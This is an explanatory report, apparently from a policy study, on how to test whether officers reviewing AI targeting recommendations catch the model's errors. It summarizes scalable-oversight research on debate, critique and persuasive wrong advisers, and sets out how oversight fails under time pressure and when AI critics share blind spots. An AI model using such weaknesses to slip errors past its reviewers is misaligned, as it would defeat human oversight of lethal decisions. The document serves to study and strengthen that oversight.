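Adding approvers helps less than it seems to. If four people each had an independent 30 percent chance of catching the error, it would get past all of them about 24 percent of the time. But if only the first person sees the driver's original words and the others cannot catch the error, it gets through 70 percent of the time. Testers can plant an error in the summary, record the wording at every handoff, and identify the last person who could realistically have caught it.

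## What can research on supervising stronger models contribute?

The last person in a position to catch an error in a model's summary may lack the time or knowledge to redo the model's work. AI developers have a similar problem when they train models on people's ratings. Their research on this problem, called scalable oversight, is mainly for training and evaluating models, but the experiments put people in roughly the position of a targeting officer, who has to accept or reject work that they couldn't have produced and can't fully check.

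### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried out a simplified version with people. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The full design has five steps:

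1. Researchers choose a task that experts can do, but that ordinary participants can't do reliably and the model often gets wrong.
2. Participants do the task with the model. They can question it however they like, but can't consult experts or anything experts have written.
3. They stop when they think their results are reliable.
4. Experts check the results and compare them with what they would have achieved themselves.
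5. Researchers change the method of supervision and start again.

This is already close to a test of human judgment. In a targeting version, the participants would be officers working at their normal pace. The experts, whose answers would serve as the ground truth, would be analysts who had studied the whole file for weeks or written the case themselves. Officers aren't amateurs, but on a busy day they have less time than the experts had, which creates a similar gap.

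Bowman and colleagues let participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and used published answer keys in place of experts. One task had exam questions from many fields. The other had questions about a 5,000-word story, and participants had five minutes to answer each question.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
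| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve with the model. A tester could calculate how much of the gap between unaided people and experts the model's help closes:

Share of gap closed = (accuracy with help − unaided accuracy) ÷ (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

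That comes to about 55 percent for the exam questions and 63 percent for the story.

These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each but left out the best one, who had beaten the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, feedback that intelligence analysts rarely get. The model raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points and average confidence by 26, from 54 to 80 percent. When the participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence rating, 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time.

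In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that people did worse on the exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If someone knows 30 of 100 answers and the model is right on 60 percent of the other 70, this strategy yields 72 right answers. The pair beats the model without the person having to judge any of its arguments. That advantage shrinks as models correctly answer more of the questions people can answer themselves.

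To make the strategy less useful, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people discussed four questions with a model that had answered three of them correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer the model gave. Those who also read arguments for both answers did no better overall, although they did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

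Their other experiment gave people far more time. After seeing a model's answer, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half of them also got a list of points to look up, written by the same model. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Ten people who had only web search also averaged 73 percent.

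A test of targeting support should therefore include the score of the model alone, since an officer could match it by approving everything. *AI Consilium* reports that in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working with an AI also had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one assigned answer. That answer is right half the time.

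Early studies of debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them before reporting new experiments. In 2022, short debates about stories did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but without that advantage it did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

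In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, and half of these judges were skeptical of mainstream views on the disease. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and judges could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent over 448 sessions with a single adviser. Among judges who started out right and strongly confident, 13 percent ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 27 percent after a session with one adviser.

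Carro and colleagues tested 507 people across five set-ups, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person saw only one debate. In the basic version of debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 judges), while with a single adviser it stayed about the same (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). The debate result is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so part of the rise may be recovery from an unlucky start. Their final accuracy also isn't clearly better than guessing.

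Carro and colleagues' results on groups may be more useful to a targeting board. When they combined judges' separate votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy after a debate reached 65 percent. Letting judges discuss the case did not improve accuracy, which was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after. Board members should probably record their own votes before they discuss a target.

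Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a minimal debate in which people checking facts saw two finished write-ups with opposite verdicts. It neither helped nor hurt. The result may differ from Rahman's because Rahman's judges could ask questions and see each side answer the other. That process takes about 11 minutes per claim, so one officer would need more than 18 hours to review 100 nominations at the same pace.

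### Critique

A critic model points out flaws in another model's work and leaves the decision to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. These models were far weaker than today's, but checking summaries for flaws is very close to an analyst's task.

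McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did something similar at OpenAI with computer code. Contractors put subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug, which gave the researchers an answer key. Both a specially trained critic and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced programmers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Programmers who worked with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

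Military testers could plant errors the way McAleese and colleagues planted bugs. They asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. A planted error that a critic always catches is probably too easy, because software could remove it before a person sees it. McAleese and colleagues also compared planted bugs with ones that reviewers had caught in ordinary use. The ordinary bugs were more natural but easier to spot, since somebody had already spotted them. A targeting test that takes all its errors from past incidents would have the same bias toward easy errors, because nobody recorded the ones that went unnoticed.

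AI critics may also make reviewers' judgments more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove much, but if a whole board reads one critique, agreement among its members is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who reviewed the material independently.

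User ratings are no more reliable for judging AI critics than for judging chatbots. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of people involved in a large AI conference, with 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but the survey didn't measure whether the reviews led to better decisions.

### Evidence without a verdict

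Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. They showed different parts of this output to separate groups of about 70 people, who checked sentences another AI had written. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
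|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without the AI |

Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. The AI's verdict and reasoning helped further when it was right but led people to over-rely on it when it was wrong, so they produced no significant gain overall.

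Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern among 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This seems to contradict the study by Chanda and colleagues, in which dermatologists gave up right answers far more often when a source seemed to back the model. Both results make sense if sources protect readers who notice that a passage doesn't support the answer, and mislead readers who think it does.

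When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, quotations no longer helped. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the full output with a confidence score made people less accurate than they were alone. A display that helps a new analyst could therefore make an experienced one less accurate.

Jain's best overall result came from accepting the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and sending the other sentences to people, along with quotations. Accuracy reached 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone, but people never checked about 85 percent of the sentences. In targeting, this method would mean giving up human approval for most targets. A staff could instead have a person review every file and use the AI's confidence to decide which files get a second reader.

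### A wrong adviser as a measuring instrument

A staff could build debate, critique or evidence displays into its daily work as safeguards. Researchers include the single adviser as a baseline for debate, but they can also use one that argues persuasively for a wrong answer to measure how well people resist bad advice. Such an adviser belongs only in tests and should never be connected to a live targeting system.

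Rahman's data already contain such a measurement. When the single adviser contradicted judges, their over-reliance rate was 51 percent (in 140 sessions) and their under-reliance rate was 25 percent (in 83 sessions). In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to whether the adviser was right was about 0.65, where 0 means guessing.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a wrong adviser more systematically. In its third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly on science and probability, and then got advice on five. For each student, an AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four cases or for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that students were on average 95 percent sure of. Only some students learned the correct answer after each case.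 Some talked with the AI, while others saw only a one-line recommendation. The table shows how many gave up the right answer in the fifth case.

| | After a conversation | After a one-line recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the results; AI had been right four times | 67% | 25% |
| Learned the results; AI had been wrong four times | 21% | 6% |
| Didn't learn the results; AI had been right four times | 38% | 19% |
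| Didn't learn the results; AI had been wrong four times | 48% | 16% |

Students who didn't learn the results failed to adjust to an adviser that had been wrong every time. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. Students who did learn the results became warier of a bad adviser, but when the same adviser had a good record, they found its next falsehood very convincing. Targeting staff could have either problem. If they seldom find out whether a target was valid, they may not notice that a tool is poor. If they do find out and the tool is good, they may miss its rare errors.

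Conversation more than doubled the effect of a recommendation alone, from 17 to 42 percent overall. The increase isn't purely a persuasion effect, because a conversation adds arguments. In the first experiment, conversations averaged 1.2 minutes, which happens to match the 72 seconds per decision that the Army's goal implies.

A military version would need some changes. The adviser in the fifth case was always wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have looked perfect. Officers should also get correct advice, argued just as hard. The test should include ordinary errors too, since most model mistakes don't come from an instruction to persuade. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers planted misinformation that imitated common model errors, such as outdated facts, and checked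 whether it influenced people's finished work. Officers should agree to some deception beforehand and learn the truth afterward, as Jones's students did.

### A target file argued for and against

Suppose a model nominates an old garage in a port town as a drone workshop. The file, which is invented, contains five reports:

- March: an informant saw a delivery of small engines.
- April: a drone engineer's phone connected to the nearest cell tower on four evenings.
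- May: satellite images show men carrying long boxes inside.
- June: a local newspaper reports that a trade school has rented "the old garage".
- July: images show 30 bicycles outside on weekday mornings.

The officer reads the nomination, estimates a 70 percent chance that it is right, and then follows a debate. The model arguing for the strike points out that reports from an informant, a phone and a satellite all suggest a workshop. Its opponent replies that all three reports are older than the school's lease. The first model answers that the town has two old garages and the newspaper gave no address. The opponent notes that the cell tower covers half the town and that no earlier image shows bicycles. The officer then asks both what evidence of a workshop dates from after June. There is none, so the officer refuses the target for now and asks for new images.

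Other methods would use the same five reports. A critic might write that the newest evidence for a workshop is from May. An evidence display would list the key passages by date, and the officer might spot the problem in less than a minute without reading any argument. A single adviser used for measurement would present only the case for the strike.

Testers could give each version to a comparable group of officers. They would also need a matching file in which the target is valid because the school rented the other garage and July images show drones in the yard. Comparing officers' decisions on the two files would show whether a debate helps them tell valid targets from invalid ones or only makes them more cautious.

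If the newspaper report were absent, perhaps because the model's search missed it, the opposing model could still mention the cell tower and the bicycles, but its case would sound like quibbling. The officer would see a weak argument lose to a strong one and might end up more confident in the target than if they had read only the file.

### What doesn't carry over to targeting

The experiments had answer keys because researchers chose questions that experts could settle. Targeting also involves judgments on which experts disagree, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current oversight methods break a hard task into parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly. When the task is vague, some of its parts are vague too. A debate might help an officer establish how many families live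 next door to the workshop, but the officer would still have to decide how to weigh their safety against destroying it.

The participants were also mostly crowdworkers, students and freelancers, and many had plenty of time. Rahman's sessions took 11 minutes, and Recchia's researchers had 20 minutes per question. No one has shown that debate or critique helps an officer who has 72 seconds. Oversight could also become less reliable as models grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

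Debaters, critics and the model that wrote the file may share blind spots. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors are correlated among copies of the same model that grade answers. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, and mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent. If two models each miss a share p of errors, with correlation ρ, then:

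Share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 20 percent and no correlation, both models miss 4 percent of errors. With a correlation of 0.7, they both miss about 15 percent, and the critic catches only about a quarter of the errors that got past the first model, instead of 80 percent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that in 82 of 83 cases where one AI judge was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Using a critic from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

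Classified evidence raises a different problem. Debate did best in early experiments when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but those debaters had the whole text. A model on a military network may not have access to the report that would clear the garage. If it does, the officer may lack the clearance to open that report and would have to trust the model's quotation.

An adversary can also plant evidence that both sides of a debate accept. In Recchia's first experiment, many of the people who overcame a wrong answer did so by catching the model in a contradiction. If three forged reports agree with each other, there is no contradiction to catch. People may not recognize deception even after they have noticed errors. In Jones's first experiment, students who learned that an adviser had been wrong every time rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally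 likely explanations, although the adviser had instructions to mislead them. If someone forged the engine delivery and arranged for the engineer's phone to be near the garage, both models would argue about what the reports mean, and the officer would need a source outside the file to discover that the reports are false.

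## How would a test of targeting support run, and what result should pass?

In the test below, the testers write the files themselves because officers can't be sure which reports in a real file an adversary forged. The testers know exactly what is false, so they can check whether anyone notices. The test is an illustration, not an official procedure, and its cases and results are invented.

### The claim and the participants

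Suppose a language model reads the reports on a possible target, writes a one-page summary and recommends approving or refusing the target. A reviewer, who can open the reports, then approves the target, refuses it or asks for more information. Asking for more information counts as not approving, because the target does not go forward for now.

A test needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and "the tool supports human judgment" is too vague for that. A better claim is that reviewers with the tool approve no more invalid targets and refuse no more valid ones than similar reviewers without it, and that they miss no more of the tool's mistakes than a limit set beforehand allows.

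The reviewers should be targeting staff from the units that will receive the tool, with the training those units normally get, rather than developers, who know too much about where their model fails. Testers should draw names from duty rosters instead of asking for volunteers, who may be keener or more careful than their colleagues. They should then assign the reviewers to groups at random.

Each reviewer decides alone, because a crew of four that agrees on one answer gives testers only one decision, and they would need about four times as many people to collect the same number of decisions. Full crews can work through a smaller set of files afterward to show whether passing a file along the chain catches more errors.

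### Fifty files and ten planted errors

Each reviewer gets 50 files about an invented country, 30 describing valid targets and 20 describing invalid ones. The model correctly recommends approving all the valid targets and rejecting ten of the invalid ones, but it wrongly recommends approving the other ten. A reviewer who rejects every target would catch all ten of the model's errors but also turn down 30 valid targets.

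The ten wrong recommendations come from four types of seeded error:

| Seeded error | What the summary contains | What the reviewer could find in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | "The building houses a militia unit" | The record is three years old, and last month a report described a blood bank there |
| Invented source | "A second informant confirmed the delivery" | The cited report doesn't exist, and the file has only one informant |
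| Omitted civilian indicator | Nothing about the upper floors | Two reports mention laundry on the balconies |
| Overstated confidence | "Almost certainly a radio relay" | The original analyst gave it a roughly even chance |

The exercise's rules forbid approval when the evidence is this thin, or when nobody has estimated the harm to civilians who may be present. The right answer in all four cases is therefore not to approve yet.

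Three senior analysts and a military lawyer, all from outside the program, write the answer key. They read the reports without the model's summary and with no time limit, and testers drop any file on which the four disagree. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, experts similarly reviewed the fictional patient cases until they agreed. The paper recommends language models as a cheap way to write such cases, but the model under test shouldn't write its own because its prose might be unusually easy for it to summarize.

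Testers write a sound summary and a flawed one for every invalid target, and decide at random which version each reviewer sees. Otherwise the files with wrong advice might also be the harder ones. Testers prepare and save every summary in advance, because a model can describe the same file differently each time. This means reviewers can't question the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports the same weakness in most randomized trials of language models in diagnosis, because they used fixed written cases. A separate session with the live tool could let reviewers question the model, but testers would have less control over what each reviewer sees.

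Software testers already do something similar. DoD Manual 5000.101 defines "negative testing" as deliberately giving software invalid or unexpected inputs to see how it responds. This test applies the same method to the reviewer and the software together.

### People alone, people with the model, the model alone

One group of reviewers gets only the reports, and another also gets the model's summary and recommendation. Testers score the model without a reviewer as well.

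A 2024 medical trial, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, shows why a test should also score the model by itself. Fifty physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76 percent for physicians with a language model and 74 percent for those without it, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The model by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the lack of a clear improvement was at least partly due to how physicians used it. Comparing only the two groups of physicians would have made the model look nearly useless.

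The unaided group is just as important, because only the difference between the groups can be due to the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, counted a wrong answer as over-reliance whenever the AI's suggestion was also wrong. By that measure, tutors who saw only the AI's label had an over-reliance rate of 66 percent. But people who saw no AI suggestions also got some of the same questions wrong, although significantly fewer. A wrong suggestion can also make people do worse than they would have alone, as happened in a simulation with 223 health professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

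Planting errors makes the model's own score harder to interpret. The testers arranged for its recommendation to be right in 40 of the 50 files, so a reviewer who agrees with every recommendation scores 80 percent. To learn the model's real error rate, testers have to run it on files they haven't edited. They can use hundreds of these because no reviewer has to read them, though someone still has to write the answer keys.

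Having the same people work without the tool and then with it would require fewer people than using separate groups. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, first alone and then with a model's help, so some of any improvement could have come from seeing the cases again. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) waited two weeks before showing 28 pathology experts the same 20 tissue images again with AI advice. Using separate groups avoids the effect of seeing cases twice altogether.

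Half of the reviewers with the tool commit to an answer before they see its advice, so testers can calculate over-reliance. The other half see the advice immediately, so testers can compare the two groups and see whether committing first changes final decisions.

### Time pressure and persuasive wording

Every reviewer does half of the files at 72 seconds each, the pace that the Army's goal implies, and half at six minutes each. The session takes three hours, or six for reviewers who answer first without the advice and then get the same time again with it. Half of the summaries are plain lists, and half present the same facts in confident paragraphs. Testers rotate these versions so that each file appears at both paces and in both wordings.

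Researchers disagree about how time pressure affects reliance on automated tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as well established that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, and uses one-hour and four-hour limits on programming tasks to check whether its new measure of reliance works. But Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting studies, including one in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. In their own experiment, people abandoned correct first answers after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

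A test that records only "approve" or "refuse" would miss larger errors of this kind. Testers could also ask reviewers how many civilians are in the building, before and after they see the summary, and calculate a measure that Rosbach and colleagues describe:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a reviewer first estimates 40 civilians, the summary gives 10, and the reviewer settles on 25, the weight is 0.5 because the reviewer has moved halfway toward the advice. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people move about 30 percent of the way on average. The formula doesn't work when the first estimate already equals the advice.

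The closest precedent for testing the effect of wording is *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from the Army Research Laboratory and two universities. The researchers asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers dropped cases in which the style had changed the prediction, so that people in different groups were reacting to the same advice.

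The explanations didn't make people more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, and people took much longer to decide after reading them. The participants weren't specialists, and Marusich and colleagues told them the right answer after every decision, whereas targeting staff seldom learn it. Still, the result suggests that adding any explanation may matter more than making it forceful. Testers could check this by including a third version that gives only the recommendation.

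### What to log

| What testers record | What they learn from it |
|---|---|
| First answer, advice and final answer | Over-reliance rate, under-reliance rate and weight of advice |
| Shares of wrong and right recommendations that reviewers reject | Sensitivity and threshold |
| Approvals of the same nomination in each wording | Persuasion effect |
| Which reports the reviewer opened | Whether the evidence was on the screen, though not whether the reviewer took it in |
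| Time from the summary's appearance to the decision | Whether care declines late in the session |
| Answers to a few questions afterward, such as who lives upstairs | Whether the reviewer knew what the summary left out |

In a targeting test, the log should start timing when the summary appears, because reading is part of the job. Marusich and colleagues displayed explanations word by word and started timing only after the last word had appeared, which is reasonable for comparing groups but leaves out most of the reading.

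### How many reviewers?

Suppose a first test finds an over-reliance rate of 18 percent, and the program office hopes a redesigned screen will cut it to 8 percent. These are close to the adjusted rates that Kahn and colleagues estimated for the public and for cadets. Because the rates come from two different populations, the difference between them is a plausible effect size for planning, but not evidence that a redesign can achieve it.

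The unaided group can't take part in this comparison, because people who get no advice can't over-rely on it. Both groups must use the tool, one with the old screen and one with the new. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates. Testers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in either direction. The number of trials for each group is then:

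n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 18 and 8 percent, n is about 173 trials. Each trial is a file on which the reviewer's first answer was right and the advice is wrong.

The formula assumes that every trial is independent, as if 173 people each reviewed one such file. Ten trials from one person reveal less than one trial from each of ten people, because a careless reviewer will tend to be careless throughout. If m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same person, testers multiply n by:

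Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each person completes ten trials and the correlation between trials by the same person is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and each group needs about 330 trials, or 33 people. The correlation is a guess until a pilot study measures it. If it is 0.3, each group would need about 64 people, nearly twice as many.

A planted error counts as a trial only if the reviewer starts with the right answer. If reviewers do so in only eight of the ten files, 33 people produce about 264 trials, which is too few. The testers would need either 37 people per group or more planted errors for each person.

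Comparing the two paces takes fewer people, because each reviewer works at both and can be compared with themselves. About 156 trials at each pace would be enough to detect the same fall from 18 to 8 percent. Testing whether confident wording does more harm under time pressure would take roughly four times as many trials, assuming the extra effect of the combination is the same size.

A small study can detect an effect without measuring its size precisely. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered before and after seeing a model's output. When the output was biased, the odds that their answers failed to improve were about 46 times higher, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 6 to 5,868. Biased output clearly had an effect, but that interval is too wide to use in setting a limit for a targeting tool.

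Testing takes even longer when errors are rare. A reviewer will see ten errors in 50 files if one file in five contains an error, but needs 500 files if only one in fifty does. Reviewing 500 files takes 30 hours at the paces above, or 60 for someone who gives first answers. Most testers will therefore plant errors more often than the model makes them, which may keep reviewers more alert than they would be in live work.

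### What zero failures shows

Suppose three of the ten planted errors in each session are omitted civilian indicators. Thirty-three reviewers would together face about 100 of these omissions. Even if nobody approves any of the affected targets, that would not show that reviewers never make this mistake.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warned surgeons against a similar conclusion. Some were reporting series of keyhole operations without any deaths. The paper recommended a formula often called the rule of three. If something has happened zero times in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is about 3 ÷ n.

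If reviewers have a true failure rate of p, their chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3 ÷ n. After 100 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 percent, because reviewers who fail 3 percent of the time would still get through 100 trials without a failure about once in 20 attempts.

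Here too, repeated trials by the same people provide less information than independent trials. If each person completes three trials and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.1, 100 trials provide about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.6 percent.

To show a failure rate below 1 percent, reviewers would need about 300 independent trials without a failure, and to show one below 0.1 percent they would need about 3,000. Requiring zero failures can also mean rejecting good tools. If reviewers' true failure rate with a tool is 0.5 percent, half of what the program allows, they have only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Running more trials and allowing a few failures would make the test fairer.

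### Three ways to set a pass mark

Suppose the test produces these results:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid targets approved when the tool's advice is right | 20% | 5% |
| Invalid targets approved when the tool's advice is wrong | 20% | 45% |
| Valid targets refused | 15% | 8% |

Reviewers without the tool never see its advice, so their approval rate is the same in the top two rows. The tool gave wrong advice on half of the invalid targets, so reviewers who used it approved 25 percent of all invalid targets in the test, which is worse than the 20 percent approved by reviewers without it.

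But the testers chose that mixture. Suppose 1,000 real files contain 100 invalid targets, and the model recommends approving 20 of these. Its advice is then wrong for one file in fifty. If the rates from the test held, reviewers with the tool would approve 4 of the 80 invalid targets that the model flags and 9 of the 20 that it misses, for a total of 13, compared with 20 without the tool. Reviewers would approve fewer invalid targets with the tool than without it as long as the model missed fewer than 37.5 percent of them. A program office therefore can't judge the result without knowing the model's error rate on unedited files.

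A test could require staff with the tool to do no worse than unaided staff. This standard is easy to defend because a tool that meets it makes the present situation no worse, but the result depends on which baseline the testers choose. Unaided staff who have to read a whole file in 72 seconds will probably do badly, so almost any tool will look good by comparison. If staff now take six minutes per file, the fair comparison is between staff using the tool at its intended pace and unaided staff taking six minutes.

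A "no worse" standard also needs a margin, because no test can prove that two rates are equal. If each reviewer sees 20 invalid targets, the unaided error rate is 20 percent and the correlation is again 0.1, a test with about 36 people per group could rule out an increase of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Ruling out an increase of 5 points would take about 146 people per group.

The program could instead set a fixed limit on severe errors, such as approvals of sites where civilians are present, so that fewer harmless mistakes can't offset dangerous ones. Or it could limit the total number of civilians at risk across all the invalid targets that staff approve, so that approving an empty shed would count for much less than approving a hospital.

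The table compares two tools, with tool A being the one from the test. All the figures are per 1,000 files.

| | Invalid targets approved | Of those, sites with civilians | Civilians at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest number allowed | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Staff without a tool | 20 | 6 | 60 |
| Staff with tool A | 13 | 8 | 45 |
| Staff with tool B | 18 | 3 | 230 |

Tool A beats the baseline and stays under the harm limit, but it exceeds the ceiling on severe errors because staff approved eight sites with civilians, mostly small farmhouses. Tool B stays within that ceiling but exceeds the harm limit because one of the three sites with civilians that staff approved was a crowded hospital.

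Staff without a tool also exceed the ceiling on severe errors. If the program office rejects tool A for exceeding it, staff will go on approving 20 invalid targets instead of 13, although two fewer of them will have civilians present. The ceiling might still be right, but if so, the existing procedure also needs fixing.

The harm limit probably comes closest to what people care about, but a test can measure harm only roughly. The result for tool B depended on one hospital, which a different set of files might not have included. It is probably best to require a tool to match the baseline and stay under a ceiling on severe errors, and to use the harm figures to decide which errors count as severe.

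### Do strict marks cost too much speed?

Critics of strict pass marks have a good case, because a missile launcher that survives when a reviewer hesitates may be used to kill people the next day. Delay does harm outside targeting too, since CSET, a Georgetown University research center, argues that decision support can help with almost any decision that depends on large amounts of varied data. At an Air Force experiment in May 2026, Captain Adam Sochia said a task that had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now took so little time that they could finish five or six, according to DefenseScoop. That is one officer's account, and the Air Force was still analyzing the data.

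Strict pass marks can also lead reviewers to reject good advice. In the example above, the model alone would approve 20 invalid targets per 1,000 files and refuse no valid ones. Reviewers with the tool approve 13 invalid targets but refuse 72 valid ones, or about ten for every invalid approval they prevent. If they believed one severe error would end the program, they would probably refuse many more valid targets. The pass mark should therefore limit refusals of valid targets as well as approvals of invalid ones.

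However, reviewing files faster can increase the total number of errors. Suppose unaided staff review 100 files a day and the tool lets them review 500. At the rates above, they would approve 6.5 invalid targets a day instead of 2, even though the rate per file falls by about a third. They would also approve 414 valid targets a day instead of about 77. A commander may accept the extra errors for the extra valid targets, but a pass mark per file would hide the increase in errors. To set a limit on errors per day, or per operation, someone would have to decide how many are acceptable.

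Checking may also take less time than critics fear. Breaking Defense reports that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the framework the Air Force uses for its experiments. If the other steps take hours, a few more minutes of review will hardly delay the strike. Some checks can also happen before an operation starts. Major General Claude told The War Zone that the two-week sprint to develop the tool that failed to account for clouds left "not enough time to build in the checks and balances". With more time, developers could make the software check the forecast automatically.

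### Who sets the mark, and what happens after a failure?

Testers can measure how often reviewers approve a blood bank as a target, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. A program manager usually wants to field the tool and the vendor wants to sell it, so neither should set the pass mark. A senior official who will answer for the strikes, such as the head of a combatant command, should set it with advice from military lawyers and sign it before anyone sees results. Independent testers should then work out how many trials the mark requires and warn the official if the planned test is too small.

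Manual 5000.101 contains parts of this arrangement, though it excludes generative AI. It has testers assess a system's risks to the mission, which could help the official decide which errors are severe. It leaves test organizations to define an adequate test, and program managers to write the criteria that trigger further testing once a system is in use. It doesn't assign anyone to decide how many wrong approvals are too many.

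A failure should stop the use that the test covered until a corrected version passes. The log can help the program office choose the correction:

- If reviewers accept invented sources, developers should have the software check that every cited report exists. People shouldn't have to spend their attention on something a database query can catch.
- If reviewers never open the report that would expose a stale record, the screen could show the relevant passage and its date beside the claim.
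- If they open the report and still miss the problem, practice with planted errors might help, although training has a mixed record against automation bias.
- If they fail only at 72 seconds, the command could restrict the tool to deliberate targeting, where staff have more time.
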